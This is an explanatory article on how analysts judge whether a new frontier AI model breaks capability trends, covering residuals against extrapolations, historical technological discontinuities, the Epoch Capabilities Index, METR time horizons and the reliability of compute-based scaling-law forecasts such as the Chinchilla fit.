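# Testing whether a new frontier AI model breaks the trend: capability jumps, release gaps and scaling extrapolations

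## What it means for a model release to break a trend

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time of its release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build such models, and every few months one of them releases a flagship, the model it presents as its most capable. OpenAI's flagship was GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Because "frontier" is a relative term, researchers often define it by record scores. For example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model.

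The scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or software bugs to fix, that many models attempt and that comes with a marking scheme. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, and most stop distinguishing between the best models within years or even months, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out. To track progress over a long period, analysts therefore combine many benchmarks into a capability index, or estimate the length of task a model can complete (its time horizon).

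The scores of record-setting models tend to fall near a line when plotted by release date. Ho and colleagues, who put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, found the frontier rising by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. To test whether a new model breaks the trend, an analyst extrapolates, extending the line to the model's release date, and writes down the predicted score before the model comes out. Once the model has been released and tested, the analyst subtracts the predicted score from the measured one to get the residual. The order matters because anyone who picks the curve after seeing the score can usually find one that makes the model look either ordinary or extraordinary.

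*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public evidence, argues that an extrapolated date means something only if the observations are comparable and the stated uncertainty includes changes in the measuring instrument. The same conditions apply to residuals, so a large residual alone does not show that AI itself has changed.

### Scatter, jump and acceleration

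A hypothetical developer releases a model every six months, and its first five models score 100, 106, 108, 116 and 120 on some index. The best-fitting straight line rises by 10 points a year, from 100 to 120, and every score is within 2 points of it. Six months after the fifth model, the line reaches 125.

If the sixth model scores 127, its residual is +2, which is no larger than the series has shown before. That is ordinary scatter, and a slightly lucky training run or benchmark noise would account for it. If the model scores 135, its residual is +10, which is five times the largest earlier miss and needs explaining. It may be a jump, a one-off rise above the earlier trend after which progress continues at the old pace, or an acceleration, a lasting increase in the slope.

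| Month of release | Earlier trend | Scatter | Jump | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 125 | 127 | 135 | 135 |
| 36 | 130 | 129 | 140 | 150 |
| 42 | 135 | 136 | 145 | 165 |

In month 30 the last two columns hold the same number, so analysts cannot tell a jump from an acceleration from the sixth score, however precise the measurement. The columns first differ in month 36. After a jump the residual stays at 10, while under acceleration it grows to 20 and then 30. Analysts often express the difference as a slope ratio, which is the slope after the breakpoint (the date at which they let the fitted trend change) divided by the slope before it. Here the ratio is 1 for the jump and 3 for the acceleration. Someone who computes the pace from the fifth and sixth models alone gets 30 points a year in both cases, and may mistake the jump for a lasting tripling of the pace.

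The developer may also have only brought some progress forward. The seventh and eighth models might score 135 as well, and the series would be back on its old line by month 42. Checking for this requires more releases, but the wait need not be long. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubled slope within two to three months, but with frequent false alarms.

### Time or compute on the horizontal axis

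The trends so far have been plotted against calendar time, but they are also commonly plotted against training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An analyst who extrapolates over time predicts what developers will have by a given date, which combines the effects of everything that normally improves by then, including budgets, chips, algorithms and data. An analyst who extrapolates over compute predicts what a training run of a given size should yield.

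Ho and colleagues write the relation to compute as

C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the gain from each step up in (log) compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. From three families of Meta's LLaMA models they estimate k at 0.168, and at the frontier b has risen by about 0.3 a year. Training compute for frontier models, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year. With the 0.3 from algorithms that makes 0.57, close to the calendar trend of 0.55. (The two ought to agree, since b is whatever compute leaves unexplained.) The calendar trend is in effect a compute trend and an algorithm trend added together, and it holds only while the sum does.

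Suppose a developer releases a model six months after the last record and trains it on thirty times as much compute, where normal growth would have given a little over twice as much. The calendar trend predicts a gain of 0.275. The compute trend, with algorithms improving at their usual pace, predicts 0.168 × ln 30 + 0.15, or 0.72. A model that gains exactly 0.72 is almost ten months ahead of the calendar trend and exactly on the compute trend. Both readings are correct, since the capability came early because of the extra compute. Conversely, a model that matches the calendar trend with no more compute than its predecessor is above the compute trend.

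The split is less precise than the formula suggests. Estimates of k range from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families, and on these data the yearly saving in compute from better algorithms could be anything from nothing to fiftyfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale, so developers at the compute frontier get far more out of new algorithms than small developers do. This makes b depend partly on F, which is a more basic problem for the split.

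In the comments on Nuño Sempere's essay *A prior for technological discontinuities*, two readers disagreed over a similar choice of measure for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. One called GPT-3 a central example of continuous progress because OpenAI had followed a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to inputs such as compute, and the law had held. The other replied that the law was irrelevant, and that the right measures were how far GPT-3 had lowered the best error on record and how long its training had taken. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and came about four months after the previous largest model, which had 17 billion. The first reader thought any discontinuity there would be in spending rather than technology. That distinction is sound, but it does not help someone whose plans depended on when such a model would arrive.

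### Measuring a discontinuity in years

A residual of 10 points means little to anyone who does not know the index. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, converts it into time. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a discontinuity is abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would suggest, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early:

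size in years = residual ÷ earlier yearly rate

For the invented sixth model this gives 10 ÷ 10, or one year. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* instead converts the progress since the last data point into years at the old rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. The sixth model gained 15 points in half a year, which would have taken a year and a half at the old rate, so it was again one year early. Under this method, if a field makes no progress for a century and then returns to the old trend in a single jump, the discontinuity is zero.

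*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a real example from suspension bridges. From 1826 to 1929 the record span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which is well over a century of growth at that rate.

The size of a jump in years is the gain divided by the old rate of progress, so a modest gain over a slow trend can equal an enormous number of years. The choice of curve matters just as much. AI Impacts found that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early against an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years early against a hyperbola fitted to the warships that preceded it.

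AI Impacts' example from AI is computer chess. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports a 2007 jump in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings, worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. A later case study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates what looks like the same jump to 2008 and puts it at four years. The two accounts may differ because the jump fell between two year-end ratings and only the later account subtracts the year that elapsed. The best program was rated 2935 at the end of 2007 and 3238 a year later, after an average gain of 57 points a year since 1984. That increase equals 5.3 years of progress at the average rate, or 4.3 after subtracting the elapsed year.

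Some of this came from faster hardware. The association switched to a faster test computer just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The program was a real advance, because its release also brought a big jump on other rating lists that had not changed their hardware. But the average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points at the changeover, and subtracting those points leaves a surplus of only about two years. The top rating then barely moved for four years, and by the end of 2012 it stood at 3221, about where the old trend line would have put it.

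### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts devised the measure to learn how common such events are. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 technological trends (38 in its closing summary). Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons, put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier course. All ten were robust, meaning that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Five more robust events put a trend ten to a hundred years ahead. Another 48 events were smaller or less robust. Each was at least ten years ahead of the best-guess line, but the record was too noisy, short or irregular for the gap to be remarkable.

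Large robust discontinuities appeared in 32% of the trends, but at only 1.4% of the individual data points. The 1.4% figure is more useful for assessing a single release.

Both figures are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, gathered from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, and image searches for abrupt graphs. It then pursued the ones for which it could find data. AI Impacts says this skews the collection towards large discontinuities, and treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound.

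Sempere tried to avoid the problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had a "big" discontinuity. The sample is better, but his measurements are less reliable because he used his own judgement after reading mostly encyclopedia entries. A commenter noted that AI Impacts had investigated eight of the 50. Sempere had marked seven of those as plausibly having a big discontinuity, and AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three. Sempere himself estimates that closer to 10% of technologies have large and robust discontinuities.

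Neither base rate is easy to apply to frontier models, because the events differ in size. The smallest discontinuity that AI Impacts counts is ten years of progress. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, that is 5.5 units, more than five times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Disputes about new models usually concern months. The two AI trends in the AI Impacts study, chess and image recognition, contain no jump as large as ten years. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

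Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change of pace at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for instance, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year from then on. If the pattern is real, a jump is some evidence that faster progress will follow. AI Impacts calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, and there are counterexamples, such as the tallest Egyptian pyramid, after which nobody built anything higher for nearly four thousand years.

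### Why the answer matters

A jump makes every later date earlier by the same amount, while an acceleration moves distant dates more than near ones. Suppose an important capability requires a score of 180. The invented developer would reach that score five and a half years after the sixth release on the old trend, four and a half years after it with a jump, and one and a half years after it with an acceleration. Real forecasts are similarly sensitive to whether progress has accelerated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* estimates that AI agents will be able to carry out week-long subprojects by the late 2020s if the longer-run trend holds, and by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration persists.

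Safety preparation depends on the answer because developers have written trend breaks into their safety policies. Anterola and colleagues collected the thresholds in force in mid-2026 for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's refers to a doubling of the rate of progress, if automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and OpenAI's to a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. All three describe accelerations, so a company that mistakes a jump for an acceleration may take costly measures too soon, while the opposite mistake could lead it to delay them. Anterola and colleagues add that faster progress may deserve extra precautions whatever its cause, since it brings forward the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons.

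The same evidence bears on an older dispute about whether AI will pass human ability gradually or in a sudden leap. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects merely powerful systems to come before overwhelmingly powerful ones, with progress that may be very fast but still follows a curve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that capability leaps once it passes certain thresholds, much as a nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass. AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large discontinuity convincing enough to raise its estimate above a very low base rate, though it regards the question as open. It also notes that a large discontinuity is arguably a precondition for a single party to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, so the effort spent planning for that outcome should depend on how likely a discontinuity is.

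## Choosing a scale on which to measure a capability jump

The invented developer's models scored 100, 106, 108 and so on "on some index", and the arithmetic works only if every point on that index represents the same amount of progress. Real models are scored on benchmarks by the percentage of tasks they solve, and a percentage point does not always represent the same amount of progress.

### What is wrong with percentages

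A benchmark separates models only while they score in the middle of its range, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out. Models of very different ability can all score 0% on a benchmark that is too hard for them, or close to 100% on one that is too easy. The range can also be narrower than 0 to 100%, because random guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and errors in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%.

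Steps in the middle are uneven too, because their size depends on which tasks the designers happened to include. Lizka Vaintrob's essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A model that scores 20 percentage points more than its predecessor has solved about 60 more of them. The same 20-point gain could come from training that made the model much better at mathematics in general, or from the model picking up a single skill that all 60 problems needed.

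Better test design is only a partial solution. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to models near that level and useless for other models. Spreading the questions across more difficulty levels widens the test's range but leaves few questions at each level, so the results get noisier.

The same model can also look strong or weak depending on the test. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini at medium effort scores 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. Each score depends on both the model and the test, so an analyst has to separate the two to assess the model.

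### The Epoch Capabilities Index

School examiners have long had this problem, since they need to compare students who sat different exams. Their solution is item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the test items together. Epoch AI applies it to AI models in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rests on one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

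C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how steeply the score rises with capability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Solving the formula for capability gives

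C − D = (1/α) × ln(score/(1 − score))

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 27% is about one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 50% is level with it, and one that scores 88% is two units above it. Going from 27% to 50% is therefore a gain of about one unit, and going from 27% to 88% is a gain of about three. Each unit adds fewer percentage points near the top, where one more unit raises the score from 88% to 95% and the next raises it only to 98%.

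When judging a capability jump, a benchmark's slope, or how steeply its score rises with capability, matters as much as the score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would see the score nearly triple and might well report a leap.

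The formula also lets Epoch AI compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models link them. Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and scored 50%, while a new model was tested only on a hard one and scored 73%. A model released between them scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, this linking model is two units above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is three units harder. The old model is level with the easy benchmark and the new model is one unit above the hard one, so the new model is four units more capable.

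In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, and the links are inconsistent with each other. Ho and colleagues, whose paper is the basis of the index, searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduced 1,324 scores. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index uses 41 benchmarks and a Bayesian fit that gives a range of plausible values for each model. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, since scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

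The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. If an analyst adds ten to every capability and every difficulty, or doubles them all and halves the slopes, the predicted scores stay the same. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old commonsense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Epoch AI also refits the whole index when new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Anyone who makes a prediction on the index should save the version they used.

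A single number leaves things out. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models leaned the other way. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. With one axis, a release that is mainly better at coding gains more or less depending on how many coding benchmarks are in the mix. The index also works with average scores on whole benchmarks, so splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. The overall pace is less fragile than that suggests. When Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks left out, the yearly gain mostly stayed between 0.43 and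 0.64 units, around a median of 0.54. (Anthropic keeps a version of its own, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks and is not comparable with the public index.)

### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. An agent here is a model with tools that let it act on a computer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one of eight hours is to make a tool that tests trading strategies run thirty times as fast.

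METR first timed people on most of the tasks. It recruited professionals with about five years' experience on average, and for the longer tasks it paid bonuses for success and speed. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. This average suits working times because they tend to differ by multiples. Leaving out the failures probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

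Each AI agent then attempted every task about eight times, and METR marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent, the researchers fitted the curve

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are the two numbers that the fit has to find. The structure is that of the ECI formula, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. But here human workers have measured the difficulty directly, and the slope β belongs to the agent rather than to the test.

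When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The formula gives 80% when the expression inside σ equals ln 4, which happens at a task length of h/4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β between about 0.8 and 1. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would then have an 80% horizon of 20 to 30 minutes. The two horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2019 to early 2025, with the 50% horizon doubling every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days.

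A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent has about an even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chance on each task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

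The human times used for comparison also come from people new to the work. On some issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. The tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

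The two scales largely agree, although they look very different. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the ECI launched. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks from model results alone and found that it rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to complete them. The match has limits, as Toby Ord notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Some spatial puzzles are quick for people but hard for AI, and other tasks are the reverse, so human time cannot account for every improvement.

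### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Analysts can plot time horizons in minutes or as logarithms, and the choice can greatly change how a release looks. METR estimated the 50% horizon at 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6.

A log scale measures a jump by its ratio. Dividing 719 by 293 gives 2.45, or about 1.3 doublings. Kwa and colleagues measured 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025, which is nearly 12 doublings. The step to Opus 4.6 is therefore sizable, about a ninth of the distance from GPT-2 to o3.

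In minutes, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 426, while the total from zero up to Opus 4.5 is 293. Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that if minutes are proportional to capability, this one version update was a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. He grants that the example is a little unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above trend, the measurements are imprecise at that length, and at 80% reliability the step is only about 40% of what came before. But the same oddity arises with any steady exponential, because the gain over slightly more than one doubling time exceeds all the progress before it.

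This is a good reason to read horizons on a log scale, but it does not show that equal steps on that scale are equal amounts of progress.

### Do any of the scales have equal steps?

Lewis argues that none of these scales has equal steps. A thermometer does, because going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 30 to 31. Statisticians call a scale with equal steps an interval scale. To use a test score this way, an analyst needs the score to be almost exactly proportional to the skill the test measures, and that skill to be almost exactly proportional to the thing people care about. If one pupil gets six sums right out of ten and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would say 50% better.

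In the ECI, the size of the steps depends on σ, which Lewis calls the link function. Epoch AI chose the logistic curve because it is conventional. With that curve and a slope of 1, going from 50% to 88% is twice as large a step as going from 27% to 50%. With a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, it is 1.65 times as large. The difference grows near the ceiling, where the step from 88% to 95% is nearly as large as the one from 27% to 50% on the logistic curve, but less than a third as large on the straight line. Ho and colleagues tried both and found almost identical fits, with an R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the clipped line, so their data do not show which step sizes are right. Chess rating systems moved from a normal curve to a logistic one because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted, but AI benchmarks have too few scores near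 0% and 100%, and too much noise there, for a similar test.

Lewis thinks it matters more that the index assumes the curves for all benchmarks differ only in position and steepness. He sees no reason why chess puzzles and coding tasks should share the same basic curve shape. Without that assumption, the scores identify only the order of the models. An analyst could instead build a set of benchmarks with equal slopes, which would make steps on the scale equal in terms of the odds of answering correctly. Those steps would still measure success at answering questions rather than skill at the work the questions represent.

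Vaintrob trusts time horizons more than most benchmark scores because they have real units. Lewis replies that the exponential trend may reflect how human completion times work, since the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An adult recalls the answer to a multiplication that takes a child much longer, but needs weeks with textbooks for an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics can answer quickly. If so, steady gains in ability show up as exponential gains in minutes. Task length also depends on who does the task, so a two-hour task might take one contractor an hour and another four. Lewis adds that METR's log horizon closely follows the percentage of tasks solved, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about six percentage points. The horizon is still more informative than an ordinary percentage, because human times show how hard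 the newly solved tasks are.

Epoch AI takes the opposite view of its index. Its FAQ describes the scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Ho and colleagues found a result that fits this view poorly: the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people were more impressed by the earlier one. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later gap seem less impressive, or that limited data on old models made the estimate unreliable. Lewis thinks the sizes of the gaps are only a product of the modelling assumptions. It would be hard to decide between these explanations because there is no independent measure of how impressive a jump is.

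### Which claims need equal steps

On Lewis's argument, a higher score is still evidence of a better model, however unevenly the scale is marked. Most choices of link function also preserve the broad shape of the results. Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their rank order, and he expects other reasonable link functions to change small gaps between neighbouring models but not the overall picture.

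A forecast can also be wrong on a scale whose steps don't represent equal gains in capability. If an analyst predicts 150 to 154 on a saved version of the index and the model scores 160, the prediction was wrong, and stretching the scale wouldn't change that because the prediction and the result would move together. The miss is evidence against the assumption that progress follows a straight line on that scale. Suppose horizons have gone from 100 to 200 minutes in a year. Extending a straight line in minutes gives 300 for the next year, while extending one in logarithms gives 400, so a model at 400 is far ahead of the first forecast and exactly on the second. An analyst can choose between the two methods by their past performance without deciding which scale truly measures capability. METR found that an exponential described the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight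 line in minutes.

Converting a gain into time, as AI Impacts does, avoids much of the difficulty because months are a uniform unit even if index points are not. At one doubling every 207 days, the 1.3 doublings from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 equal about nine months of progress. At the 143 days that Kwa and colleagues found using 2024 models, they equal about six. Subtracting the time between the two releases gives the lead over the trend. The remaining uncertainty is which trend to use.

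| Claim | What the scale must provide |
|---|---|
| The model beats all earlier ones | Order |
| The model scored above the range predicted for it | Order, with the scale and the prediction fixed beforehand |
| The model came six months early | Order, and a trend that can be trusted up to that score |
| One developer went from 140 to 150 in half the time another took | Order |
| This jump was bigger than the last one | Equal steps |
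| The pace of progress has doubled | Equal steps |
| The model is twice as capable | Equal steps and a true zero |

Comparing two developers requires only that the scale put models in the right order, because both developers covered the same stretch of it and any distortion there affects them equally. Measuring an acceleration also requires evenly sized steps, because the faster progress happens at higher scores than the slower progress. If the steps get smaller towards the top of the scale, steady progress will look like an acceleration. To produce a reported doubling on its own, this distortion would have to shrink the steps by half. A smooth distortion would bend the trend gradually, but a sharp corner could appear where one group of benchmarks takes over from another. Lewis suspects this happened in 2024.

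Claims of a jump are easier to support than claims of an acceleration, because we can say a model arrived early without assuming that equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in capability. We do need that assumption to say that the jump was the largest ever.

### Which scale to use for a release

The ECI covers many kinds of task, so it suits a release whose strengths may lie outside software. It reuses published results, so it requires little new testing, and Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum scores on the old ones. Its weakness is that its set of benchmarks keeps changing along with the models. Vaintrob also doubts that combining many benchmarks cancels their distortions, because 20 benchmarks that show the same trend may amount to only three independent pieces of evidence.

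METR's horizon is a length of time, so it has a meaning outside the scale, and its difficulty ratings do not depend on how earlier models scored. It is better for comparing models than for measuring any one of them, because if the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single figure. The horizon's drawbacks are that an evaluation takes at least a week or two and that METR does not test every model. In May 2026, METR had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it regarded measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

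A model's fitted horizon can also fall when its results improve. Lewis reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter. The curve has a single slope for tasks of every length, so removing those failures makes it steeper, and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon rises at the same time, so both are worth checking before calling a release a jump.

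Neither scale helps much with questions about a single ability. Vaintrob recommends tracking specific milestones and comparing sample outputs from the old and new models side by side, which shows what the new model can do without quantifying the difference.

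## Predicting a new model from the compute used to train it

Nobody can measure a model's index score or time horizon until the model exists. Developers want to know what a large training run will produce before they pay for it, so they train a series of much smaller models and extrapolate from the results. This forecast is also a good baseline for calculating the new model's residual, because it already accounts for the size of the training run.

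The forecast has two steps. The first uses compute to predict loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and the second uses loss to predict the score on a task. Developers can do the first step well under controlled conditions, but the second is much less reliable.

### From compute to loss

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 3, the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^−3, or about 5%, compared with about 15% at a loss of 1.9.

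As compute grows, the loss falls along a curve close to

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b)

where L is the final loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. A is the size of the part that compute can remove, and b determines how quickly that part shrinks.

Suppose a developer trains four small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and measures compute in units of the smallest run, so that run has C = 1. The best fit is E = 1.80, A = 1.20 and b = 0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.15), or 0.71. By the fourth run, at C = 1,000, the reducible loss is 0.43 and the total loss is 2.23. The planned model will use 10,000 times as much compute as the fourth run, so C = 10^7. Its reducible loss should be 1.20 × (10^7)^(−0.15),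 or 0.11, for a total loss of 1.91.

A small error in b matters more the further the developer extrapolates the curve. If b is really 0.14, reaching the loss predicted for C = 1,000 takes 1.6 times the planned compute, and reaching the loss predicted for C = 10^7 takes 3.2 times.

An error in E is harder to notice because a different b can hide it. The second curve in this table has E = 1.70, A = 1.30 and b = 0.131.

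| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss if E = 1.80 | Loss if E = 1.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 2.66 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| 1,000 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.91 | 1.86 |
| Unlimited | 1.80 | 1.70 |

The curves differ by at most 0.012 over the four small runs, which the developer could easily attribute to noise. At the planned size they differ by 0.05. A reduction of that size on the first curve, from 1.91 to 1.86, would take 64 times as much compute.

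Real data are just as ambiguous. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published series of small runs, fitted a curve to each by the standard method, and searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. They then extrapolated the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The most and least optimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss, depending on the series. Part of this difference arises because the standard method often stops short of the best curve. But on synthetic data, two curves within 1% of the best fit still differed 75-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the range of all near-best curves instead of a single one.

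E is usually the least reliable part of the fit. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the law to separate samples of small runs and got wildly different estimates of E. When they compared two model designs, the one that did worse in the experiments appeared to overtake the other at large sizes if each had its own E, but never did if they shared one. The small runs also need far more tuning than most researchers give them. No law was visible with 4 combinations of training settings per model size, and it was accurate only with 256.

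### The dispute over the Chinchilla fit

The best-known scaling law had an error of this kind. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find out how a developer should divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. They concluded that doubling the number of parameters should go with doubling the number of tokens. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. One of their three methods was to fit the formula

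L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate that fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart. Their best fit had an E of 1.82 and a β of 0.37, compared with 1.69 and 0.28 for Hoffmann's team. The new formula implied that about 20 tokens per parameter was best, while the original implied about 70, which contradicted both the original team's other two methods and the ratio they used to train Chinchilla. The original confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required some 600,000 training runs.

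There were two causes. Hoffmann's team averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them, which made the fitting software stop too early, as the team later confirmed. The team also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which changes the part of the loss that depends on data by about 13%.

With unrounded numbers, the original and corrected formulas both predict a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. For Chinchilla, which used 4,900 times as much compute, the original formula predicts 1.92 and the corrected one 1.97. Under the corrected formula, reaching 1.92 would take about ten times Chinchilla's compute.

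*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original method and results against a range of changes and confirmed that the practical advice on how to divide compute still holds. A fitted law can evidently get this division right and still predict the loss of a much larger model poorly. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many omit details needed for replication, so outsiders often can't check the results.

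### Forecasts that developers made in advance

The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to the losses of models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it used no partial results from the run. GPT-4's final loss was almost exactly as predicted.

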